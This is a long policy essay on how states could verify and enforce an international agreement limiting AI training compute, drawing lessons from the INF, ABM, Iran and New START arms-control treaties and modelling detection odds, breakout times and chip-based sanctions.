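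In *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the startup Lucid Computing describes a more demanding trial. Lucid will install equipment on two servers, each with eight H100 chips, to check where the chips are, how the operator is using them and which model is loaded. The servers belong to a government-funded research institute and will continue doing real work during the tests. The institute also runs the red team, which tries to break the system. Lucid will not see the test plan in advance, and the two have agreed to publish the results even if they are bad.

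This separation between builder and attacker is probably the most valuable part of the project, because a company that tests its own product has an incentive to stop testing early. Lucid's targets include an error of no more than 10 percent when estimating computation from power use, and an alarm when somebody moves the chips without permission. A 10 percent error is reasonable for a first attempt, but the same margin would leave room for 10,000 chips in the large data centre discussed above.

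No results from the red team appear to be public yet, and the project is due to run for 18 months. Lucid says that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster, that nobody has solved scaling up to 100,000, and that its first version is "not a treaty-grade verification stack". It also relays Amodo Design's assessment that the basic algorithms have made significant progress, but that the security of the computers that do the reruns, the installation of taps and physical security are all behind schedule, and that attacks on a complete rerun system have not begun.

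Almost all of this work is happening in the West. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people largely agreed on what a first working system should look like. They found that China had essentially no research community working on verification for AI treaties. The Chinese government would have little reason to rely on equipment that only foreigners had designed and tried to break, so it could remain unconvinced even if the pilots succeeded technically.

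States that need an agreement before the verification technology is ready could require chips to be switched off. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the owner would have to do this for any group of chips that the available methods could not give enough assurance about, and inspectors would keep confirming that the chips stayed off. Verifying this would be much easier than verifying what running chips are doing, because a power meter can show that a chip is idle but not what a busy chip is being used for. The owner would lose the use of the chips for as long as the doubt lasted, which would give it a strong reason to help improve the methods.

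## Inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence services

Most of the technical checks on data centres still need years of work, so a government that wanted an agreement next year would have to rely largely on inspectors, interviews with staff, whistleblowers and spies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, all of which take advantage of how hard it is to keep a large project secret. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini, and those lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres.

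Researchers disagree about how much these people would reveal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective. Harack and colleagues think that both can work well when little is at stake but that a state determined to hide something important could defeat them. Earlier arms control agreements offer some evidence for each view.

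### Inspecting a data centre

Inspectors would count the chips, install cameras and compare the building with its plans. They could start as soon as the host let them in. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, already does similar work. Its inspectors visit plants under construction to look for hidden rooms and piping, and its cameras show if they have been tampered with.

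Harack and colleagues expect such visits to expose few secrets, because a person walking through a data centre sees mainly the layout, hardware and cabling, which the inspectors are there to check. The bigger problem is the number of servers. If checking a server against the registry took two minutes, checking the world's 20 million or so frontier AI chips once, at eight to a server, would take about 42 inspector-years. Spending two hours opening each server to look for alterations would take 2,500 inspector-years, and the IAEA has only a few hundred inspectors. Harack and colleagues would therefore use people for a full check when a site joins the agreement, for a second look after repairs or a specific suspicion, and for random visits.

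Inspectors also need some access to sites the other side has not declared. Arms controllers use the term "challenge inspection" for a visit to a site that the Verifier chooses. A state could abuse the right to demand these inspections to see places that interest it for other reasons, so negotiators have usually restricted that right.

### The rules of the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692. Each side first declared its missiles and sites. Inspectors then visited to check the declared numbers, watch the missiles being destroyed and confirm that bases had closed.

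For short-notice inspections, a team announced its arrival in the country at least 16 hours ahead and named the site only after it had landed. The hosts then had nine hours to get the team there. Each side could make 20 such visits a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Soviet inspectors also lived beside a factory in Utah, and American inspectors beside one at Votkinsk, where they could check what left the gates. Escorts accompanied the inspectors throughout.

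These rules would work better for verifying chips than for verifying computations. With a day's warning, an operator could hardly remove 12,500 servers from a large data centre without leaving traces, but it could stop a forbidden training run in seconds. A short-notice visit could therefore confirm the number of chips, but continuous technical checks would be needed to show what the chips had been doing.

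The short-notice visits also covered only sites that the two governments had listed, because the United States had dropped its demand to inspect anywhere. An AI agreement with the same limit would need other ways to find secret data centres.

### Testing instruments together

Even inspectors with full access need instruments that both sides trust. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they spent years arguing over whether Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. Distant seismometers could record the shock, but estimating the explosive yield from it required assumptions about the rock under the test site. The United States preferred to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushed it. This was more direct, but it meant putting American equipment on a Soviet test site.

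In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the two countries tried out the methods together. Soviet scientists came to Nevada in August to measure an American explosion, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk in September to measure a Soviet one. In 1990 the two governments agreed on new verification rules that included both kinds of measurement, and the treaty entered into force, 16 years after they had signed it. Relations were improving quickly at the time, so the experiment was not the only reason. But it gave both sides measurements of the same explosions, which they had lacked during years of argument.

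An AI version could use one data centre in each country. The host would mix some training into ordinary work without telling the visitors when, and both sides would try to find it with their own sensors and reruns. They would learn how often each method misses training or raises a false alarm, on hardware that neither side had chosen alone. The exercise would also involve Chinese engineers in developing the equipment, which so far is almost entirely Western. The main risk is that the host would learn how the visitors' instruments work and could use that knowledge to evade them later.

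### Interviewing the staff

An inspector at an AI laboratory could interview several engineers separately about the same declared training run, asking which site it used, when it crashed and who approved the restart. Engineers who had done the work should agree on most of the answers, while those reciting a cover story might contradict each other once the questions became specific enough.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes protecting trade secrets by limiting interviews to a narrow scope agreed in advance. This makes interviews easier to accept but also makes answers easier to rehearse. Better lie detection might help, though the paper advises against developing it because governments could abuse it.

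State pressure on witnesses can make interviews less useful to inspectors, as it did in Iraq. In late 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to question Iraqi scientists in private and to take them and their families abroad. In January 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported that everyone invited to an interview so far would speak only at the government's monitoring office or with an official present. Iraq's weapons programmes were over by then, although the scientists' behaviour looked like evidence of hidden weapons. Frightened witnesses behave in much the same way whether or not there is anything to hide, so inspectors can learn little from a refusal to talk in private.

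### Protecting whistleblowers

A whistleblower, unlike an interviewee, wants to inform the Verifier, but the government may be watching the employee's computer, phone and home. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the Verifier secure a building near the company's offices. The company would regularly send relevant employees there, each for the same length of time, so that nobody could tell from the visits who had reported something. Employees would use a supervised computer to read what the company had declared about their work and say whether it was true.

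An AI agreement could encourage people to report violations by offering them money, and asylum if they need it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. Similar rewards under an AI agreement could depend on independent confirmation of the report, to discourage false accusations.

Harack and colleagues doubt that such a scheme would work against a determined state. The state could keep everyone involved in the violation off the list of visitors, choose people for their loyalty, or threaten their families, and the Verifier could not rule this out. The Verifier could compare the list with published papers and the usual size of such teams, but this would not reveal threats against families. They conclude that whistleblower systems suit fairly open work, such as academic research in open societies,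 but not armed forces or secret government projects.

A secret project is much more likely to be exposed if many people know about it. If each insider has an independent 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project of 300 people has a 78 percent chance of exposure within a year, and a project of 30 has a 14 percent chance. A cheating state would therefore keep its project small, which will become easier as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

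### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The half-percent figure in this example is a guess, and the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that the true figure can be far lower. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The convention provided for no inspections, and within a few years Moscow had greatly expanded its work on such weapons under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western governments were suspicious, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected during a trip to France in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

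Biopreparat employed roughly 30,000 people at its height. If that many worked there for 15 years and only one of them talked, the rate was one disclosure per 450,000 working years. At that rate, a secret AI project of 300 people would last an average of 1,500 years before anyone disclosed it. This probably overstates how long the secret would keep, because most Biopreparat staff knew only a small part of the programme and few Soviet scientists could travel, whereas AI researchers change employers often and many have worked abroad. A commercial laboratory would probably leak much sooner than Biopreparat did, but a military project with selected staff might not.

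Inspections might not have exposed the programme either. When American and British experts visited several of its institutes in 1991, after Pasechnik had told them what to look for, their hosts still denied everything. Much of the equipment also had legitimate uses in making vaccines. But inspections would have forced the Soviet Union to hide its work from visitors, which would have taken money and involved more people in the deception.

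### National intelligence and the end of the INF Treaty

Intelligence services can recruit an official, intercept messages or break into a network without the other side's permission, and they can follow up small clues. For example, a state might build a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites, but few companies know how to do that, and a spy in one of them could reveal the project. Harack and colleagues point out that every agreement limiting nuclear weapons before the INF Treaty relied on each side's own means of observation.

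Intelligence is less useful for persuading others. If a government publishes its evidence, it may reveal how the evidence was obtained, but if it keeps the evidence secret, others have to take its word. Political scientists call this the disclosure dilemma, and it played a part in the end of the INF Treaty.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty banned. Russia denied it and accused the United States of other violations, including placing missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could also fire cruise missiles. The United States released few details for several years, presumably to protect its sources. In late 2018 it said that Russia had tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher and over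 short ones from a mobile launcher, to make the missile look permissible. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers what it said were the missile's container and launcher. American officials stayed away, saying that a display on the ground could not show how far the missile flies. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, citing Russia's violation and complaining that the treaty had never bound China.

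Longer inspections might not have saved the treaty, since they would not have covered undeclared sites and Washington had other reasons to leave. But the two sides had no shared way to settle the facts. Intelligence about a breach of an AI agreement would probably raise the same problem. If the United States claimed that a Chinese military data centre was training a forbidden model, it could not reveal its sources, and after the mistaken claims about Iraq, many governments would hesitate to believe it. An agreement could make intelligence more useful by letting a state use a secret tip to request an inspection without revealing the source.

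### What carries over from nuclear safeguards

The IAEA already compares what a state reports with what the agency's inspectors find and what it learns from public sources and other governments (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). It reaches a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. If a state declares that a plant is idle but its imports suggest otherwise, inspectors can investigate the mismatch.

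The agency learned the value of this from a failure. Before the Gulf War of 1991, its inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme in other buildings at the same site. The agency has since focused much more on what states do not declare, and many states have accepted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access. Even so, it has often learned of violations from national intelligence services.

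Krawec examined 24 of the agency's tools for possible use on AI, and discusses three in detail:

| IAEA tool | Version for AI | Krawec's view of its feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| A database of public information, which the agency updates twice a day | News, papers, patents and shipping data about models and chips | High: researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports of trade and other matters beyond what a state must declare | Developers publish their compute use, incidents and the results of safety tests | Medium: companies would have to agree |
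| An itemised list of all nuclear material at a plant | A confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low: a central body would have to be able to demand it |

The ratings measure how easy each tool would be to introduce, and the easier tools tend to be the ones that would restrain a cheating state least. A state planning a secret training run would not publish papers about it or report it voluntarily. The hardware list is the most valuable of the three, and its low rating depends on the assumption that it needs a powerful international body. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of missiles under the INF Treaty without such a body, and the United States and China could exchange lists of chips in the same way.

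Tools that measure nuclear material do not carry over to AI. Enriching uranium can leave traces that inspectors find with a cotton swab, but training a model leaves no residue in the building. Nuclear accounting works because nobody can copy plutonium, so the same method suits chips but not model weights, which can be copied.

The timing of nuclear inspections also suits AI poorly. The IAEA plans its checks around how long a state would need to turn material into a bomb, from about a month for weapons-grade material to about a year for low-enriched uranium. An operator can switch chips from permitted to forbidden work almost at once, so a monthly visit would leave the chips unmonitored for most of the month.

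### What several checks achieve together

None of these checks is reliable alone, but a cheat has to escape all of them. Suppose that inspectors would catch a secret project with probability 0.5, whistleblowers with probability 0.4 and intelligence services with probability 0.3. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

so at least one catches it with probability 0.79. False alarms add up as well. If each check wrongly accuses an honest state 5 percent of the time, at least one of the three will do so about 14 percent of the time.

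The gain shrinks when a single cause can defeat several checks. A state might put its project on a closed military base, with a small staff of trusted officers who never meet a foreigner. Inspectors can't enter, nobody talks and spies find nobody to recruit. Let *c* be the probability that a cheat manages this, and suppose that each check still has the same overall success rate as before. The combined probability of detection is then

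(1 − *c*)[1 − (1 − 0.5/(1 − *c*))(1 − 0.4/(1 − *c*))(1 − 0.3/(1 − *c*))]

| Probability that one cause defeats all three | Probability that at least one check catches the project |
|---|---|
| 0 | 79% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% |
| 40% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% |

In the last row, whistleblowers and spies add nothing, because they catch only projects that the inspectors would have caught anyway.

A new check's independence from the existing ones therefore matters more than its strength. With *c* at 30 percent, a fourth check with a success rate of only 0.3 raises detection from 65 to 76 percent if the closed base does not affect it, but only to 67 percent if the base defeats it too. Counting chips at the factory is a good candidate because it works no matter where the state later hides them.

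Dependence between checks can also make a cheating state more likely to be caught. Faking a data centre's records or altering its chips takes additional specialists, any of whom might talk. In the earlier example, if deceiving the technical checks enlarges a secret team from 30 people to 80, its yearly chance of exposure rises from 14 to 33 percent. An expert told the RAND researchers that many people in a manufacturing company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design, because it needs several approvals.

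### Whose inspectors?

The United States and China could inspect each other directly or create an international body to inspect both. Direct inspection would be faster to set up. The United States established an inspection agency within weeks of signing the INF Treaty, and both sides' inspectors were at work about seven months after the signing. Members of a new international body would first have to agree on its budget, staff and voting rules. The body would also lack a great power's intelligence services, though members could share some of what they know.

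Inspectors whom one rival sends to another work for a government that has an interest in what they find, and in the dispute over the INF Treaty, one rival's accusation carried little weight with the other. An international body could judge more neutrally, provided that the accused state cannot block it. The Biological Weapons Convention lets members take complaints to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there and could block action against itself.

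Inspectors may leak secrets whether they work for a rival state or an international body. A rival's inspector may well report everything to an intelligence service, but the hosts know this and can watch that person closely. International inspectors may seem less threatening, but they come from many countries, and the UN's formal neutrality did not stop the United States from using its inspections to spy on Iraq. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions the compromise of having a national verification office hire citizens of third countries to conduct the interviews.

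Smaller states would have little influence over a purely bilateral system, even though it would need their help. The INF Treaty had only two parties at first, but the United States had missiles in four Western European countries and had planned to put more in a fifth, the Netherlands. All five had to agree separately to let Soviet inspectors in. An AI agreement would similarly depend on the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan for the chip supply chain, and on countries such as Malaysia that host foreign data centres. These states would have more say in an international body, and more reason to accept its findings.

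An AI inspectorate modelled on the IAEA would inspect nearly every country except the two whose compliance matters most, the United States and China. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept inspections of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open. The United States and China could instead begin by inspecting each other, then hand some of the work to a separate body once there was one they both trusted. Harack and colleagues also describe the opposite order, in which a third party inspects first and direct inspection gradually replaces it. That might be easier for a government that is more worried about American or Chinese inspectors than about delay.

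## What happens when a breach is found

Even when inspectors establish that a state has cheated, they cannot make it stop. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?" He argued that a state that expects to be caught may still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (recounted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

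Iklé distinguished two kinds of military response. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) he had already separated measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement from measures that go further. Restoration alone is a poor deterrent, because the cheat wins if nobody notices and is no worse off if somebody does. Suppose a hidden breach is worth *G* to the cheat, the other side discovers it with probability *p*, and a punishment beyond restoration costs the cheat *L*. Cheating does not pay if

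*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*

If *G* is 10, *L* has to exceed 1.1 when *p* is 90 percent and 10 when *p* is 50 percent. Punishment also burdens the state that carries it out. Iklé wrote that governments must be ready to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race, and he doubted that many would do so for long.

Realists would add that no court can compel a great power. Roberts hoped that the UN Security Council could enforce arms control if its leading members cared enough to work together. That might work against Iraq or North Korea, but the United States and China can each veto any measure against themselves. Other countries may not help much either. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. So the United States and China would have to do most of the enforcing themselves.

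### From an anomaly to a response

Suppose the chip-time accounts at a declared data centre leave a month's work by 10,000 chips unexplained. The Verifier first asks for clarification, since the cause may be a faulty meter or a disagreement about the rules. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 had a permanent commission for such questions. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Podvig, 2000) reports that most American complaints in the treaty's early years concerned grey areas, and that the two sides dealt with them through agreed statements, for example on what counted as testing "in ABM mode". An AI commission would probably have to decide what counts as training.

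If the Verifier is not satisfied with the explanation, it can demand a challenge inspection. It then has to work out who was responsible before choosing a proportionate countermeasure, such as delaying a shipment of chips, because a company acting alone calls for a different response from a secret government project. If the breach continues, the injured state can suspend its own obligations and resume them later, or withdraw altogether.

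| Step | How long it took in an earlier dispute | Assumed time under an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Six years before Moscow conceded that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation | 3 days |
| Challenge inspection | About a day's notice under the INF Treaty, at listed sites only | 2 days |
| Attribution | About four years before Washington published details of Russia's cruise-missile tests | 14 days |
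| Countermeasure | 30 days to restore UN sanctions on Iran | 7 days |
| Suspension | Immediate when Russia suspended New START | Immediate |
| Withdrawal | Six months when the United States left the INF Treaty | Set by the notice period |

The assumed times in the last column are optimistic. Even so, the first four steps add up to 26 days.

### Warning before breakout

Whether 26 days is fast enough depends on the breakout time, which is how long a state needs, once it starts to cheat or withdraws, to gain a serious advantage. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used this idea. Its limits were meant to keep Iran a year away from being able to build a weapon, as Daily Sabah (2018) reported, so that other governments would have time to react. An agreement can tolerate a breach if

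time to detect + time to decide + time for the response to take effect < breakout time

For AI, the length of a forbidden training run gives a rough lower limit on breakout time. At the chip speed assumed earlier for hidden data centres, the runs would take:

| Chips used | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
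| 1,000,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

If inspectors discover the diversion after 15 days, the response begins on day 41. That is about eight months before 100,000 diverted chips would finish a training run of 10^27 operations. The response comes too late if 10^26 operations are enough to train a decisive model, or if the cheating state diverts a million chips.

After a training run finishes, the state still has to test the model and put it to use before it gains an advantage. That could take months in an army and much less in a laboratory that uses AI to develop better AI. But progress in algorithms shortens the training itself. At the historical rate given earlier, a run that takes 9.5 months today would take about three months next year and one month the year after. To keep the same margin, the parties would have to speed up the agreement's procedures or lower its limits.

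The two sides could gain time by switching off the disputed chips before they settle who is to blame. Idling 10,000 chips for two weeks would lose 3.4 million chip-hours, worth about $7 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour, which is a small loss compared with the risk of a breakout. Either side could request shutdowns just to harass the other, so the agreement would probably need a yearly quota of requests, like the INF Treaty's quota of inspections. The shutdowns would also have to cover military sites, where governments would resist them most.

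### High compliance and shallow agreements

Some scholars think all this attention to punishment is misplaced. They observe that states mostly keep their agreements although nobody enforces them, and that breaches usually come from vague wording, limited capacity or unexpected social and economic change. In their view, consultation and technical help work better than sanctions, which may set off a chain of retaliation. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) call them the "managerial" school in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*

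Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but doubt that it shows what the managerial school thinks. They compare relying on compliance rates to judging school orchestras by how many wrong notes they play. An orchestra that has stopped rehearsing can still make few mistakes if it switches from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn. Similarly, governments choose which agreements to sign, and mostly sign ones that require little of them. Downs and colleagues define an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States would comply perfectly with a ban on AI training runs a hundred times larger than anyone plans, but the ban would have no depth.

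Their model shows why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5 percent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to stop either from cheating. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the value of the agreement, so the punishment has to last longer. The deepest cut they can sustain is about 37 percent, which requires the threat of permanent retaliation.

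The history of arms control fits this pattern fairly well. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers at about the existing level, and SALT II let both sides increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington naval treaty cut deeper, and its parties violated it many times. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, and two American aircraft carriers also exceeded their limit. Downs and colleagues admit that the INF Treaty and the first strategic arms reduction treaty were deep and had little enforcement, but they argue that the Soviet system was collapsing, so it is hard to know what Moscow would have built without the treaties. This is plausible, but it makes their theory harder to refute.

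Their argument implies that a countermeasure proportionate to the victim's harm can be too weak, because a punishment has to take away at least what the cheat gained, whatever the harm to the victim. If a secret training run gains the cheat 10 and harms its rival by 4, a punishment of 4 leaves the cheat 6 ahead. But heavy punishments are dangerous when the evidence may be wrong. A sensible compromise would be to respond mildly and reversibly while the facts are in doubt, and to keep the heavier punishment for a proven breach.

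### Bargaining in the shadow of the future

The threat of retaliation works better when states care about a long future together, as the section on reciprocity showed. Fearon (1998) agrees in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, but points out that states have to agree on terms before they can enforce them. The longer an agreement will last, the more each side gains from good terms, so the longer it may hold out for them.

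Suppose that one version of an AI agreement is worth 6 a year to China and 4 to the United States, another version reverses the figures, and having no agreement is worth 0. The agreement would end *N* years from today, whenever it is signed. If the United States accepts the worse version now, it gets 4*N*. If it refuses for a year and China then gives way, it gets 6(*N* − 1), which is more when *N* is above 3. When *N* is 10, for example, it gets 54 instead of 40. Even if China is only 50 percent likely to give way, and the United States otherwise accepts the worse version a year late, holding out is better on average when *N* is above 5. China can reason in the same way, so the two may go on racing for years even though both want a deal.

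Fearon thinks this explains the early Cold War arms race better than the usual theories of cooperation do. It also means that a short AI agreement would be easier to negotiate, because less depends on the terms, but states would have less to lose by breaking it. The United States and China could make the basic duties, including inspections, permanent and set the numerical limits for only a year or two at a time. They would have to renegotiate the limits repeatedly, but inspections could continue even if a round of talks failed.

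### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983 the United States spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward. This one was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and pointed across Soviet territory, so American officials feared it could guide a nationwide missile defence.

Moscow said that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but at least some officials privately knew that it contradicted the treaty. One of them, Vitaly Katayev, said so in a note of December 1986 published by George Washington University. The military seems to have chosen the site because building at a legal one in the far north would have been much harder and more expensive, according to two former Soviet experts cited in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019).

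The Reagan administration was divided over how to respond. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, the Pentagon and the CIA wanted to consider declaring a "material breach", which would have given the United States legal grounds to end the treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department objected that without the treaty the Soviet Union could build a nationwide defence fairly quickly, while the United States had no banned project it wanted to start. In 1988 the administration instead declared that new nuclear arms agreements would be impossible until the radar was gone.

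In exchange for dismantling the Krasnoyarsk radar, Moscow first wanted the United States to dismantle its own radars in Greenland and England, and later asked Washington to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*). In September 1989 Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. The following month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that it "directly and openly violated" the treaty (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, 1989). He implied that the military had misled the civilian leadership about it. Demolition had begun by May 1990, about seven years after the radar's discovery (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

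The United States succeeded by threatening to withhold a treaty on strategic weapons, which Gorbachev wanted more than the radar station, rather than by building an illegal radar of its own. This kind of reciprocity depends on a second agreement that the violator values. Success also required a new Soviet leader, so the same pressure might have failed under his predecessors.

Washington could wait because the radar was far from finished. Big radars take longer to build than any other part of a missile defence, which is why the treaty restricted them. In a 1988 memorandum, *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, the American officials Paul Nitze and James Timbie insisted that any remedy restore the lead time the negotiators had assumed in 1972. The Soviets therefore had to tear down the buildings as well as remove the antennas. A similar rule for AI would be hard to satisfy. A cheat can delete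 a forbidden model in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere, and its engineers cannot forget what they learned. Restoring the balance might mean letting the other side do a comparable amount of work, or making the cheat give up chips.

### The Iran agreement

In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors repeatedly found that it was complying, and the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said in March 2018 that they had been able to visit every site they needed to. In May President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal anyway and began restoring American sanctions. In his announcement he called the expiry dates of some limits unacceptable, but did not claim that Iran was in violation. A day later, Amano again confirmed Iran's compliance, as UN News reported in *Iran deal represents 'significant verification gain'*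 (2018).

Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019. The French, German and British foreign ministers' *E3 joint statement on Iran* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2025) reports that by September 2025 Iran's stock of enriched uranium was 48 times what the agreement allowed, and all of it was outside IAEA monitoring. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June, and inspectors had not regained access to them. On 28 August, the three European governments started snapback, the process for restoring earlier UN sanctions, which came back into force on 27 September.

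The snapback rule prevented Russia or China from using a veto to protect Iran from sanctions. Once a party complained of serious non-compliance, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a new resolution to keep them lifted. A veto could only block that resolution, which would let the sanctions return. *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*, from the Arms Control Association, describes the process as one that cannot be blocked.

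Iran still disputed that the snapback of sanctions was lawful. It argued that the Europeans had lost the right to use the mechanism by abandoning the deal in practice, and that they had skipped the required steps for settling disputes (bne IntelliNews, *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*). An American attempt to use the mechanism in 2020 had failed after most Security Council members refused to recognise it, because the United States had already left the agreement.

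Verification of the Iran nuclear deal was working in 2018, and the deal failed because the United States no longer wanted it. Iran saw its breaches after 2019 as a response to an American breach, while the Europeans saw them as violations that justified sanctions. Each side could describe its own action as reciprocity because they disagreed about who had defected first. China would probably remember the 2018 withdrawal if an American president offered it an AI agreement, and might demand benefits that a later president could not easily take back. Snapback restored sanctions but did not by itself return inspectors to Iran, since a penalty is easier to restore automatically than compliance.

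### New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two sides stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine, President Putin suspended Russia's participation but said it would keep to the limits (Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). The United States responded by withholding its own treaty data and blocking Russian inspections, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*.

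That was a typical reply in kind, and it left both governments less informed. The United States could conclude only that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, according to an American assessment cited in *The Aftermath*, by the Federation of American Scientists. In September 2025 Moscow offered to observe the main limits for another year, without verification. Trump called it a good idea, but the United States gave no formal answer. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without an agreed limit for the first time in more than half a century.

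Replacing the treaty has been slow. The United States wants any new treaty to include China, but China refuses to join. In late September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed at a summit in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The agreement states an intention and sets no new limits.

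Washington had a reason to respond as it did, because continuing to admit Russian inspectors while receiving nothing would have rewarded the suspension. But withholding information is a poor way to retaliate, since both sides need it to judge whether the limits still hold. If China stopped admitting inspectors under an AI agreement, the United States would do better to delay chip deliveries and keep sending its own reports for a time. The two sides should also rely partly on instruments that keep working when nobody can travel, because the halt in visits between the United States and Russia was meant to be temporary and began for a reason unrelated to arms control, yet became permanent.

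### Withholding chips and models

The United States can respond to a breach of an AI agreement by stopping chip sales, but this only slows the growth of a rival's chip stock and doesn't affect the chips it already has. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and imports 20,000 a month. Six months into an embargo, it would have 120,000 fewer chips than it otherwise would, or about 11 percent fewer. That loss is serious for a government planning years ahead, but it makes almost no difference to a forbidden training run already under way. Chip sanctions therefore suit slow breaches, such as under-reporting a chip stock or obstructing inspectors.

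A company that runs its model in its own data centres can cut off foreign customers within minutes and restore service just as fast, so suspending access is a convenient first response to an unexplained anomaly. But the customers can switch to another model, and nobody can withdraw weights that are already public. Losing access would probably hurt a small country without its own developers much more than it would hurt China or the United States.

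Both measures also depend on who supplies whom. China cannot punish the United States by withholding chips, because it does not sell them there. It would need another way to respond, such as withholding the minerals that chip-makers use. Otherwise, it would have reason to reject the arrangement as one-sided.

### Chips that need permission

A lock built into the hardware, such as the renewable permits described earlier, could shut down chips that a cheating state already has. The response would then take effect after a delay of at most the length of the permit. With 30-day permits, the state could finish a 29-day training run after its rival refused to renew, but with seven-day permits it could finish only about a quarter of that run.

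As with snapback, the default matters. If chips keep running until both governments agree to stop them, the accused government can block the response. If chips stop unless both governments agree to keep them running, the accused government can't block the response, but either government can shut down the other's data centres over an unrelated quarrel. Shutdowns could also happen by mistake. If a government wrongly refuses 1 percent of weekly renewals, there is a 41 percent chance of at least one mistaken shutdown in a year, which could affect hospitals and banks. The two governments could each hold one key and give a third to a neutral body, with any two keys enough to renew, so that neither government could stop the other's chips alone. Both would then have to trust the neutral body, and few institutions could withstand the pressure it would face.

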